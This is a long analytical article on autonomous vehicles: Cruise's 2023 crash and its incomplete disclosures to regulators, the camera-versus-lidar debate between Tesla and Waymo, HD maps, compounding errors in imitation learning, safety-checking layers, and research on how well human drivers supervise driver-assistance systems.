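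The car was also already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it drove on towards another stopping place. It finally stopped because a rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. Otherwise it could have gone as far as 100 feet, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

A Level 4 car usually reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over, but in this case pulling over made the injuries worse. A car must first determine whether it is safe to move, which can be difficult when a collision has made its sensor data unreliable.

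### What Cruise left out

Cruise's managers spent the first night trying to correct early news stories that had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 am an engineer posted that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. Staff had access to the full 45-second video by 6:28 am. According to Luu's timeline, at 6:45 am the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his head of communications discussed whether to change the press statement or give the media the full video, and decided to do neither.

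More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed its regulators that day. The staff who met NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had planned to let the full video "speak for itself". They played it or tried to, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon and immediately asked about the dragging, which suggests that NHTSA and the DMV had missed it.

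Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day. Although its written report, due within a day of the crash, had to describe what happened afterwards, it left out the dragging. The report Cruise filed ten days after the crash also left it out. The paralegal who submitted that report had checked for updates, but nobody had said to add anything. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country.

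Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The law firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators. But in November 2024 prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Luu, who read the whole Quinn Emanuel report, partly defends Cruise, arguing that such behaviour is normal in technology companies and that most would probably have been less open. That may be true, but unlike most technology companies, Cruise needed a regulator's permission to drive heavy vehicles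 near pedestrians.

NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, and Cruise amended four other crash reports that had lacked details about what its system did. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*, so Cruise could survive the fines. Losing the permit did far more damage, because for months Cruise had no driverless service to justify GM's spending.

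For more than a year, GM's executives said that Cruise's robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024). But on 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding them because of the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own team, develop Super Cruise towards full autonomy in private cars, and save more than $1 billion a year. GM did not mention the crash in the announcement. It's impossible to say whether GM would have kept funding the robotaxis if the crash had never happened, but Ford had left for similar financial reasons without a crash.

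### Which influence is documented

The clearest evidence of influence is in court records. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's car project, left in January 2016 and founded a company that Uber bought that summer. Waymo sued Uber the following year, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files. Uber, which never ran a driverless service of its own, settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million but denied using Waymo's secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020.

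People also took their experience to new firms legally. Aurora's three founders were Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project; Sterling Anderson, who had run Tesla's Autopilot programme; and Drew Bagnell, from Uber's self-driving unit. Urmson's role at Aurora and Lou's at Pony.ai make Waymo's influence on later driverless firms hard to dispute, but we can tell little from their careers about which of those firms' design choices came from Google.

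Diess's message makes software updates the best-documented example of Tesla's influence. There is also good reason to credit Tesla with leading ordinary buyers to expect driver assistance on city streets. Better chips and networks would probably have led to such a product eventually. But without Tesla it might well have come later and stayed longer in expensive cars, since carmakers such as GM and Ford had already chosen to limit hands-free driving to highways.

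There is much less evidence that other firms copied Tesla in relying on cameras and end-to-end learning. XPeng's cars resemble Teslas in both respects, but end-to-end learning is older than Tesla, and a firm could drop lidar just to save money. Tesla's example may have made these choices easier to defend to a board of directors, but that is conjecture, and confirming it would require internal documents like Diess's message.

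The idea that Tesla's success drew Ford and GM back to driver assistance is also conjecture. Both companies already had such systems when they gave up on robotaxis, and both cited cost as a reason. Waymo's role in GM's exit is easier to establish. GM cited competition, and by December 2024 Waymo was the only company running a large paid driverless service in the United States.

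## Whether cameras and a single neural network are enough

XPeng and BYD chose sensors for driver assistance, where a driver can make up for what the car misses. A driverless taxi has no driver to do that, but Tesla runs its taxis without the lidar, radar, detailed maps and separate checking software that Waymo relies on.

### How a car measures distance

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so the software has to work out distance from clues. One clue is size. If the software recognises a car and assumes that it is 1.8 metres wide, it can calculate:

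distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the image

The focal length and the width in the image are both in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the car is 36 pixels wide at 50 metres and 12 pixels wide at 150 metres. An error of one pixel changes the distance estimate by about 1.4 metres at 50 metres and by 12 to 14 metres at 150 metres. The software can also estimate distance from the point where the tyres meet the road, or from how far an object shifts between video frames as the camera moves. A neural network learns to combine such clues well enough for most traffic. It is more likely to go wrong with something unfamiliar, such as an overturned lorry, because apparent size is little guide to distance unless the network recognises the object.

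Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light to an object and back. The round trip to an object 100 metres away takes about 667 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres at any distance. The software doesn't need to recognise the object first. Radar measures distance in the same way with radio waves. It also measures speed directly, because movement changes the frequency of the echo, whereas a camera system has to estimate speed by comparing several uncertain distances.

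| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Inferred from the image | Measured | Measured |
| Speed | Inferred from several frames | Usually inferred from several scans | Measured |
| Signs and traffic light colours | Yes | No | No |
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lights | Works normally | Works normally |
| Low sun | Glare can hide objects | Little affected | Not affected |
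| Fog and dust | Loses sight of objects | Loses range, because particles scatter the light | Little affected |
| Fine detail | Very good | Good and improving | Poor, so a bridge can look like a stopped car |

### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss one hazard in 10 million. But some causes, such as thick fog, affect both. If a tenth of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the lidar, both will miss about one hazard in 100,000.

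Because fog affects both cameras and lidar, the two together miss a hundred times more often than the first calculation suggested, though still only a tenth as often as cameras alone. A better lidar would hardly help, since fog causes nearly all the remaining misses, but adding radar would help much more. This is a good reason to fit three kinds of sensor, but the figures are only illustrative, and neither Tesla nor Waymo has published the real ones.

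The calculation also assumes that the car responds whenever either sensor detects something. Musk objected to this in an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025): "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He argued that the ambiguity makes a car less safe. It's a fair question, because a car that brakes for either sensor also brakes for the false alarms of both. If the cameras raise one false alarm every 1,000 miles and the lidar raises two, the car will brake needlessly about three times over that distance. If it waits until both agree, it will rarely brake needlessly, but it will miss every hazard that either sensor misses.

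Engineers don't have to make the software trust the same sensor in all conditions. They can train it to rely on the camera for the colour of a traffic light and on the radar in fog. Disagreement between sensors is also useful, since a radar echo from a road that looks empty is a good reason to slow down. Combining sensors can still go wrong. Cruise's car had a camera view of the woman's legs throughout the 2023 crash, but its collision system relied on lidar tracking and placed her beside the car.

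Musk also said that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because their sensors conflicted. The cars later drove on highways until the construction-zone incidents of November 2026.

### A $200 lidar

Cost used to be Tesla's simplest argument against lidar. The market researcher Sigmaintell found that the price of a lidar has fallen from $80,000 to $200, according to 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026). 央广网's *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (2026) reports that Hesai, a large Chinese maker, sold its lidars for an average of 1,297 yuan (about $190) in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 35% less than a year earlier. Lidars have also improved, from the 64 or 128 scan lines that used to be standard to 896 and 2,160 in new designs described by 金融界.

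Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* argues that the cost of each vehicle matters because serving the American ride-hailing market would take millions of them. Four lidars at $200 each would add $800 to a Cybercab, or less than 3% of Tesla's $30,000 price. The true figure would be higher, because the car would also need wiring, cleaning equipment and computing power for the extra data. Robotaxis also tend to use more expensive rotating lidars, and Chinese firms have 95% of the world market, so trade restrictions could keep an American company from paying the Chinese price. Even so, the cost of lidar no longer seems likely to determine whether a robotaxi is affordable.

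Chinese carmakers fitted more than 1.3 million lidars to passenger cars in the first four months of 2026, nearly half as many as in all of 2025. Yao Yuan, the finance chief of the lidar maker Seyond, told 每经网 (2026) that the debate about whether cameras could replace lidar had been fading since the second half of 2025. Seyond has a commercial interest in that view, and XPeng is still an exception to the move toward lidar.

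Cheap sensors can be risky. Zhang Ruifeng, who heads an industry association in Guangdong, told the Chinese news site CNR (央广网) that suppliers under price pressure tend to cut testing and quality control first. One carmaker recently recalled cars because a manufacturing problem might have damaged a power chip inside the lidar. Such damage could make driver assistance switch off or fail to start.

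### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating crashes of Teslas in poor visibility since October 2024. It began with four crashes with FSD on, and by March 2026 it was examining nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

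The alleged defect is in the software that detects when the cameras' view has deteriorated. Tesla introduced this software when it began to give up radar in 2021, and NHTSA suspects that it doesn't work well enough. People usually manage to drive in fog with only their eyes because they notice the fog and slow down, and in principle a car with only cameras could do the same. But the car has to use the degraded images themselves to judge how much they leave out, whereas radar would provide a separate check.

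Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company told investors that "direct photon counting" had solved the problem of glare. Tesla says the network uses the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, in which bright areas may be washed out. That could well help with low sun, but it can do much less about fog, which scatters the light before it reaches the camera.

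In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also demanded all material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

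The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar had prevented crashes, and Electrek reported that engineers had tried to persuade Musk to keep it. But the document isn't public, and its title alone is weak evidence. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August, and NHTSA has not announced an outcome.

Nine crashes is a small number for a system that customers have used for billions of miles. The true number is probably higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. Drivers must also have prevented some crashes by taking over, which nobody could do in a Cybercab.

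### Why complaints about sudden braking fell

Another NHTSA investigation ended much better for Tesla. It began in February 2022 after owners complained that their cars braked for no visible reason, often on sunny highways with shadows across the road. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA and Tesla together received reports about roughly 25,900 of them, or nearly 4%.

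NHTSA found no collisions and closed its investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles in the summer of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that complaints to the regulator fell from about 300 when the investigation began to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022.

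Tesla removed radar partly to reduce false alarms, but NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) found that some of the data coincided with the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing radar may have made false braking worse until better software dealt with it. This is decent evidence for Tesla's view that software can make up for a missing sensor. It is not conclusive, because complaints also rose and fell with news coverage, and some owners may have stopped reporting. NHTSA also stated that closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

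The two investigations may be connected. The easiest way to stop a car from braking at shadows is to make it wait for stronger evidence of an obstacle, but then it may brake too late for a real one in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla which updates since April 2023 reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates made the software miss more hazards. Until Tesla's answer is public, the fall in complaints shows only that false braking became rarer.

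Sudden slowing can also be more dangerous than it was in the cases NHTSA closed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona with driver assistance on. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Both cars were from 2020, so the investigation did not cover them. Tesla redacted its account, and the cars may have stopped for some other reason, such as the driver becoming unresponsive.

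Waymo's 200 million driverless miles show that cameras, lidar and radar work in combination, but not that each is necessary, because every car had all three. The miles therefore can't establish Waymo's claim that they make it "clear" that cameras are not enough. Tesla's ten million miles show that cameras can be enough on many streets in Texas and Florida, but that is too little driving to show how the cars cope with rare hazards in bad weather.

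A better test would be to remove sensors one at a time. Waymo could train its software with and without lidar, run each version on the same recordings of fog, glare and darkness, and publish how many hazards each missed. Its engineers have done something like this in training but have released no figures. NHTSA has asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Those distances, together with the car's stopping distance, would show how fast it can safely drive in each condition.

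### What a map adds

An HD map is useful for some of the same reasons as a second sensor. If a parked lorry hides a stop sign, the car's cameras and lidar can't detect the sign, but the map still shows where it is. Sun and fog don't affect a map either, so its errors mostly have different causes from the sensors' errors. Waymo also uses maps to begin its safety checks before it opens a new area, so that it can offer driverless rides there from the first trip.

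But maps go out of date. A map may still show a lane that a construction crew closed that morning, and a car that relies on it too heavily will drive into the closure. Maps can also be wrong from the start. Cruise's map had an error in the edge of the lane where its car should have stopped. Each city's map also costs money to make and maintain. Musk has called Waymo's local approach "quite fragile", and in January 2025 he told investors that Tesla had a general AI solution that did not need high-precision local maps.

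Tesla nevertheless prepared its first service area, in Austin, in great detail. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine people who had labelled video for Tesla and one of its former self-driving engineers. Two of the former employees said that Tesla filmed the area's traffic lights, road signs and other features for months before the launch, and that staff annotated the video. The labelling department in Utah doubled to about 300 people in half a year and worked mainly on preparing the Austin service, which had 10 to 12 cars.

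Tesla had done the same on a smaller scale for the Cybercab's unveiling at a film studio in October 2024. For weeks, staff drove the prototypes along the route every night from 6 pm until dawn, and labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and lane lines.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. It could argue that annotating video is different from giving the car an HD map. A car with an HD map looks up the position of each lane as it drives. Annotated video may instead be used to teach the network what a kerb looks like anywhere, or to test the software before passengers use it. But a network trained heavily on a few streets can learn those particular streets, in effect storing a map in its parameters. One former employee told Reuters that the car had learned to operate in a restricted zone and that "you can't get creative outside of that".

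Tesla's network also uses ordinary navigation maps, according to Teslarati. These maps show which roads connect but not the exact position of each lane. Both firms therefore use maps and prepare each area in advance, but their cars store different amounts of map detail.

Four of the people Reuters interviewed thought it could take years to expand the service safely, and staff considered such detailed preparation impossible on a broad scale. Tesla has opened seven more cities since April, so this seems too pessimistic about the number of cities. If each had needed half a year's work by 300 people, Tesla would have had to hire far more labellers or start much earlier. Much of the work for Austin, such as teaching the cars to pick up passengers, was probably useful everywhere. Tesla may also now check new areas less thoroughly, and its driverless record is too short to rule this out.

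Tesla could use data it already has to test whether FSD depends on local preparation. Customers use FSD both inside the robotaxi zones and in similar neighbourhoods that nobody annotated. With the same software and mix of roads, Tesla's approach depends on local preparation if drivers take over much less often per mile inside the zones, and local preparation makes little difference if the rates are equal. Waymo could run the opposite test by removing the map from supervised cars in a city where they already drive.

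### How small errors grow

Tesla once divided driving among separate programs too. Ashok Elluswamy has said this made faults easier to find but "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. For example, it is hard to write a rule that predicts whether an animal by the road will cross. A network can learn such judgements from millions of examples of human driving.

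However, a network that copies human drivers can compound its own mistakes. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (later a co-founder of Aurora) worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the network makes a wrong decision with probability ε at each step while it is in situations like those the human drivers were in. If it stays in such situations for T steps, it will make about εT wrong decisions. But once a mistake takes the car into an unfamiliar situation, the network may get every later decision wrong too. A mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T decisions, so the expected number of wrong decisions can be as high as εT².

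A network that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute of driving. If ε is one in 100,000, it will make an average of 0.006 wrong decisions in that minute when its errors don't spread, and up to 3.6 when they do. Driving for twice as long doubles the first number but quadruples the second. The second number is a worst case, because a car that drifts by a few centimetres on a wide, straight road can usually correct itself.

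Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy in 2011. They let the network drive, had an expert label the correct action in the situations it reached, and retrained it on those examples. If the expert can recover easily from the network's mistakes, the errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T². Tesla's recordings of driver takeovers are somewhat similar, but they cover only the mistakes that a driver noticed.

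Closed-loop simulation also lets the software learn to recover from its own errors without risk. In the 2025 paper *RAD*, Gao and colleagues trained an end-to-end driving network by combining imitation of human drivers with trial and error in digital replicas of real streets. The network had about a third as many collisions as networks trained only by imitation. The other vehicles in the replicas repeated their recorded movements, so the study provides little evidence of how the network would deal with drivers who respond to it.

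The same year, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple went further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, training software without any human examples by having it drive among copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. But it solved only part of the problem, because it received the positions of other road users directly and did not have to find them in camera images.

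Compounding errors are therefore a good argument against pure imitation, but not against a single network. A system of several parts has the same weakness if its planner only imitates human drivers. A single network can also be trained in a closed loop, and Teslarati reports that Tesla has built its own simulator for its network.

### What a separate check can catch

In practice, engineers can't easily fix one behaviour of a single network without changing others. The former employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some kinds of driving and made others worse. Screens in the Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, which one former employee said went "up and down like the stock market". NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and asked the company to define the term. In software, a regression is normally something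 that used to work and no longer does.

If a driving system is made of separate programs, engineers can rewrite the program that recognises stop signs without changing the one that handles lane changes. Waymo has given up some of this advantage by moving to a few large models. It relies on its checking layer to block a dangerous path, whichever part of the main model caused it.

The layer helps less when it and the main model fail for the same reasons, as is also true of sensors. If the main model proposed a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, a layer that caught nine out of ten would let one through every million miles. But if a quarter of the dangerous paths came from objects that neither the model nor the layer had detected, at least one would get through every 400,000 miles on average, however good the layer's rules were. To do better, the layer would need its own way of detecting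 objects, preferably with different training data and software.

Some mistakes break no rule that is easy to check. Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and entered closed lanes in 2026, and the layer did not prevent those errors. A car can misread an officer's gesture and then follow a path that is physically safe and that the software classifies as legal. Waymo says the layer uses AI, including reinforcement learning, which may help it judge such scenes. But the more the layer has to interpret a scene, the more likely it is to make the same mistakes as the main model, and the harder it is for engineers to prove what it will do. Mobileye's distance rules, by contrast, come with a proof but do not protect against obstacles the car fails to detect.

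A strict layer will also sometimes block a good path. If it never let the car cross a solid line, the car would wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. Human drivers make such exceptions all the time, and Elluswamy said this kind of judgement was hard to write down.

Even so, it seems better to have the layer than not. A simple check on whether the planned path runs into an object the car has already detected takes little computation and will catch some serious errors. The rest of the system does not have to consist of separate parts, so Tesla could add such a check to a single network.

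To show how much its layer contributes, Waymo would need to publish how often the layer overrides the main model, how many of those overrides prevented a collision when engineers replayed the scene in simulation, and how many collisions happened on paths the layer had approved. If the layer almost never prevented a collision, Tesla would have good reason to leave out a similar one.

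## Whether people can supervise a car that rarely fails

In a Level 2 car, the driver does the job of Waymo's checking layer. A person's one advantage is that human eyes and judgement often fail for different reasons than a neural network does. But a program checks its millionth path as thoroughly as its first, and many safety researchers doubt that a person can. They expect drivers to check less as the car improves.

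### Lessons from control rooms

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. She wrote that engineers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over from it.

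Bainbridge thought people would do badly at both. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are".

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual is happening. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A driver may have two or three seconds to understand the situation and take over. Bainbridge thought failures that develop that fast could be handled only by a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences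 of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most operator training.

The half-hour limit on attention may not apply to drivers, because a motorway gives them more to watch than a dial that never moves. Most people who use driver assistance also drive by hand some of the time. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would lack those skills. It is too early to see that effect on the road, because nearly all of today's drivers learned in ordinary cars.

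### A better car and a worse team

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. The car will crash once every million miles. Engineers then improve the software until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles. If months without a mistake lead the driver to relax and miss one in 50, the car will crash every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

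The general rule is:

miles per crash = miles per mistake ÷ share of mistakes the driver misses

| Miles between the car's mistakes | Share the driver misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | All | 1 million |
| 10 million | All | 10 million |

Better software makes the team less safe only if the share of mistakes the driver misses rises faster than the number of mistakes falls. That share can't exceed 100%, which limits the harm. In this example, once the car goes more than a million miles between mistakes, the team is safer than it was at the start even if the driver catches none of them. The danger comes before that point, when the car is reliable enough that people relax but still makes too many mistakes to drive alone.

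These figures are invented. They also compare two versions of the same assistant, so they don't show whether either is more dangerous than a person driving without one. But the same worry applies to FSD (Supervised). Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* argues that the system makes far fewer mistakes than it did a year earlier and that more drivers are becoming complacent as a result. That is a journalist's judgement, and testing it would require knowing how the share of mistakes that drivers miss changes as the software improves.

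### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

Three fatal crashes shaped this debate, and the NTSB investigated all of them.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. The driver died. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The lorry driver had failed to give way, but the NTSB also blamed the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot and a design that allowed it. The board concluded that force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, and it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find a better one.

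On 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved triangle between a highway and an exit. The car sped up to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The state had not yet replaced the barrier's cushion, which an earlier crash had damaged. The driver, an Apple engineer named Walter Huang, had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, but he had a game running on his phone and did not brake or steer.

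The third driver was a professional safety monitor in an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The monitor was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that the monitor would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one, and had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving.

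Investigators study crashes, where supervision has failed. These cases show that people can miss a hazard in plain view for several seconds, but researchers have to observe ordinary driving to learn how often that happens.

### Where drivers look

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied where drivers looked before and after the 290 times they switched off Autopilot on the highway in non-emergencies, according to CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021). Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on, especially when they glanced down or at the central screen. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reports that the average glance was 0.3 seconds longer than in manual driving, and that the proportion lasting more than two seconds was 425% higher. At 65 mph, a car covers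 58 metres in two seconds.

CleanTechnica cautions that looking away does not always mean inattention. A driver may sensibly check the navigation when the road ahead is empty. Someone who has just taken the wheel also has an obvious reason to look ahead, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference between Autopilot and ordinary manual driving.

Other studies followed drivers for longer. IIHS and MIT compared ten people who had only adaptive cruise control with ten who also had lane centring. Both groups were equally attentive at first, but the drivers with lane centring grew less attentive as they got used to it, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020).

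In a later study, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off. Volvo improved its attention reminders during the project. Unlike the earlier groups, the drivers with the new reminders didn't become more distracted over the month, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also begun to recruit people who drove more on highways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the reminders.

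Mueller, Gershon and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on Tesla in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024). They gave 14 people who had never used such a system a 2020 Model 3 for a month, after an hour and a half of training. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention reminders, or about one every three miles.

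| | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the trip) | 9 | 1 |

The fall in escalated reminders and lockouts suggests that stronger warnings work, but drivers were also learning how long they could ignore the car. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time around initial reminders that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by nine points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Drivers had learned to do just what the sensor required, much as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

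The sample was small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers also analysed only the periods around reminders, when drivers are likely to be inattentive. The results are therefore weak evidence of how drivers behave over an average Autopilot mile. They do show that behaviour can change within weeks, so a short test drive is a poor way to judge how well people will supervise a car they own.

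### What FSD users report

Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people who used FSD. One admitted to falling asleep on the highway for a few seconds. Another said that on long drives "you could zone out" and not remember that you were driving. One felt nervous when he went back to driving by hand, a sign of the loss of skill, or at least of confidence, that Bainbridge predicted.

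Other drivers remained suspicious of FSD. One had driven through some intersections about a hundred times and said the car behaved the same way 98 times, then did something different "out of the blue". This driver never fully trusted FSD and stayed ready to take over. Another had to relearn what to trust after every software update.

Both kinds of answer fit the theory. A car that surprises its driver at one intersection in 50 gives far more reminders to watch it than one that does so once a year. But we can't tell from the interviews how common either attitude is. Mukherjee and colleagues found many of their participants through social media and personal contacts, and 15 of the 17 used FSD for at least 90% of their driving. The interviews also took place from March to July 2024, and Tesla has improved the software a great deal since.

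Surveys suggest that overconfidence is widespread and not confined to Tesla drivers. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) describes an IIHS survey in which 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users may have trusted Super Cruise because restricting it to certain roads made it work well, but such restrictions don't stop people from thinking of the car as self-driving.

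### The seconds after taking over

A driver who notices a mistake still has to correct it in time. In experiments where the car asked drivers to take over, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no urgency (cited in Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*). A car at 65 mph travels almost 750 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers react faster in an emergency, but a Level 2 system that has failed to detect a hazard may not request a takeover.

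Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers. About two-thirds involved carmakers' own systems, and the rest involved openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. The researchers excluded unclear cases and takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers.

The researchers measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision reached a lower point in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system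 switched off. Roughly a quarter of the closing conflicts had not ended after five seconds.

A takeover therefore often begins while the situation is still getting worse, even with an alert driver. The brakes need time to slow the car, and the gap to the vehicle ahead keeps shrinking until the two speeds match. A driver can notice a mistake and still crash, so in the supervision calculation, the share of mistakes the driver misses has to include those noticed too late.

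The same recordings provide some of the best evidence that people do supervise. Wang and Zhou built a model of how drivers brake after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven in the moments before the takeover. They compared 308 approaches to another vehicle in which the system was switched off with nearly 1,600 in which it stayed on. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted a person would. At least some of them were comparing the car's driving with their own and stepping in when it fell short. The recordings show the road, the car's motion and the driver's use of the controls, but not where the driver was looking, so the researchers couldn't tell whether drivers who left the system on had judged the approach to be safe or had not noticed it.

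### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to work out how long the hazard had been visible, an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little.

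In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers activated automatic steering on roads other than controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly ignored warnings. The update did not restrict automatic steering to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

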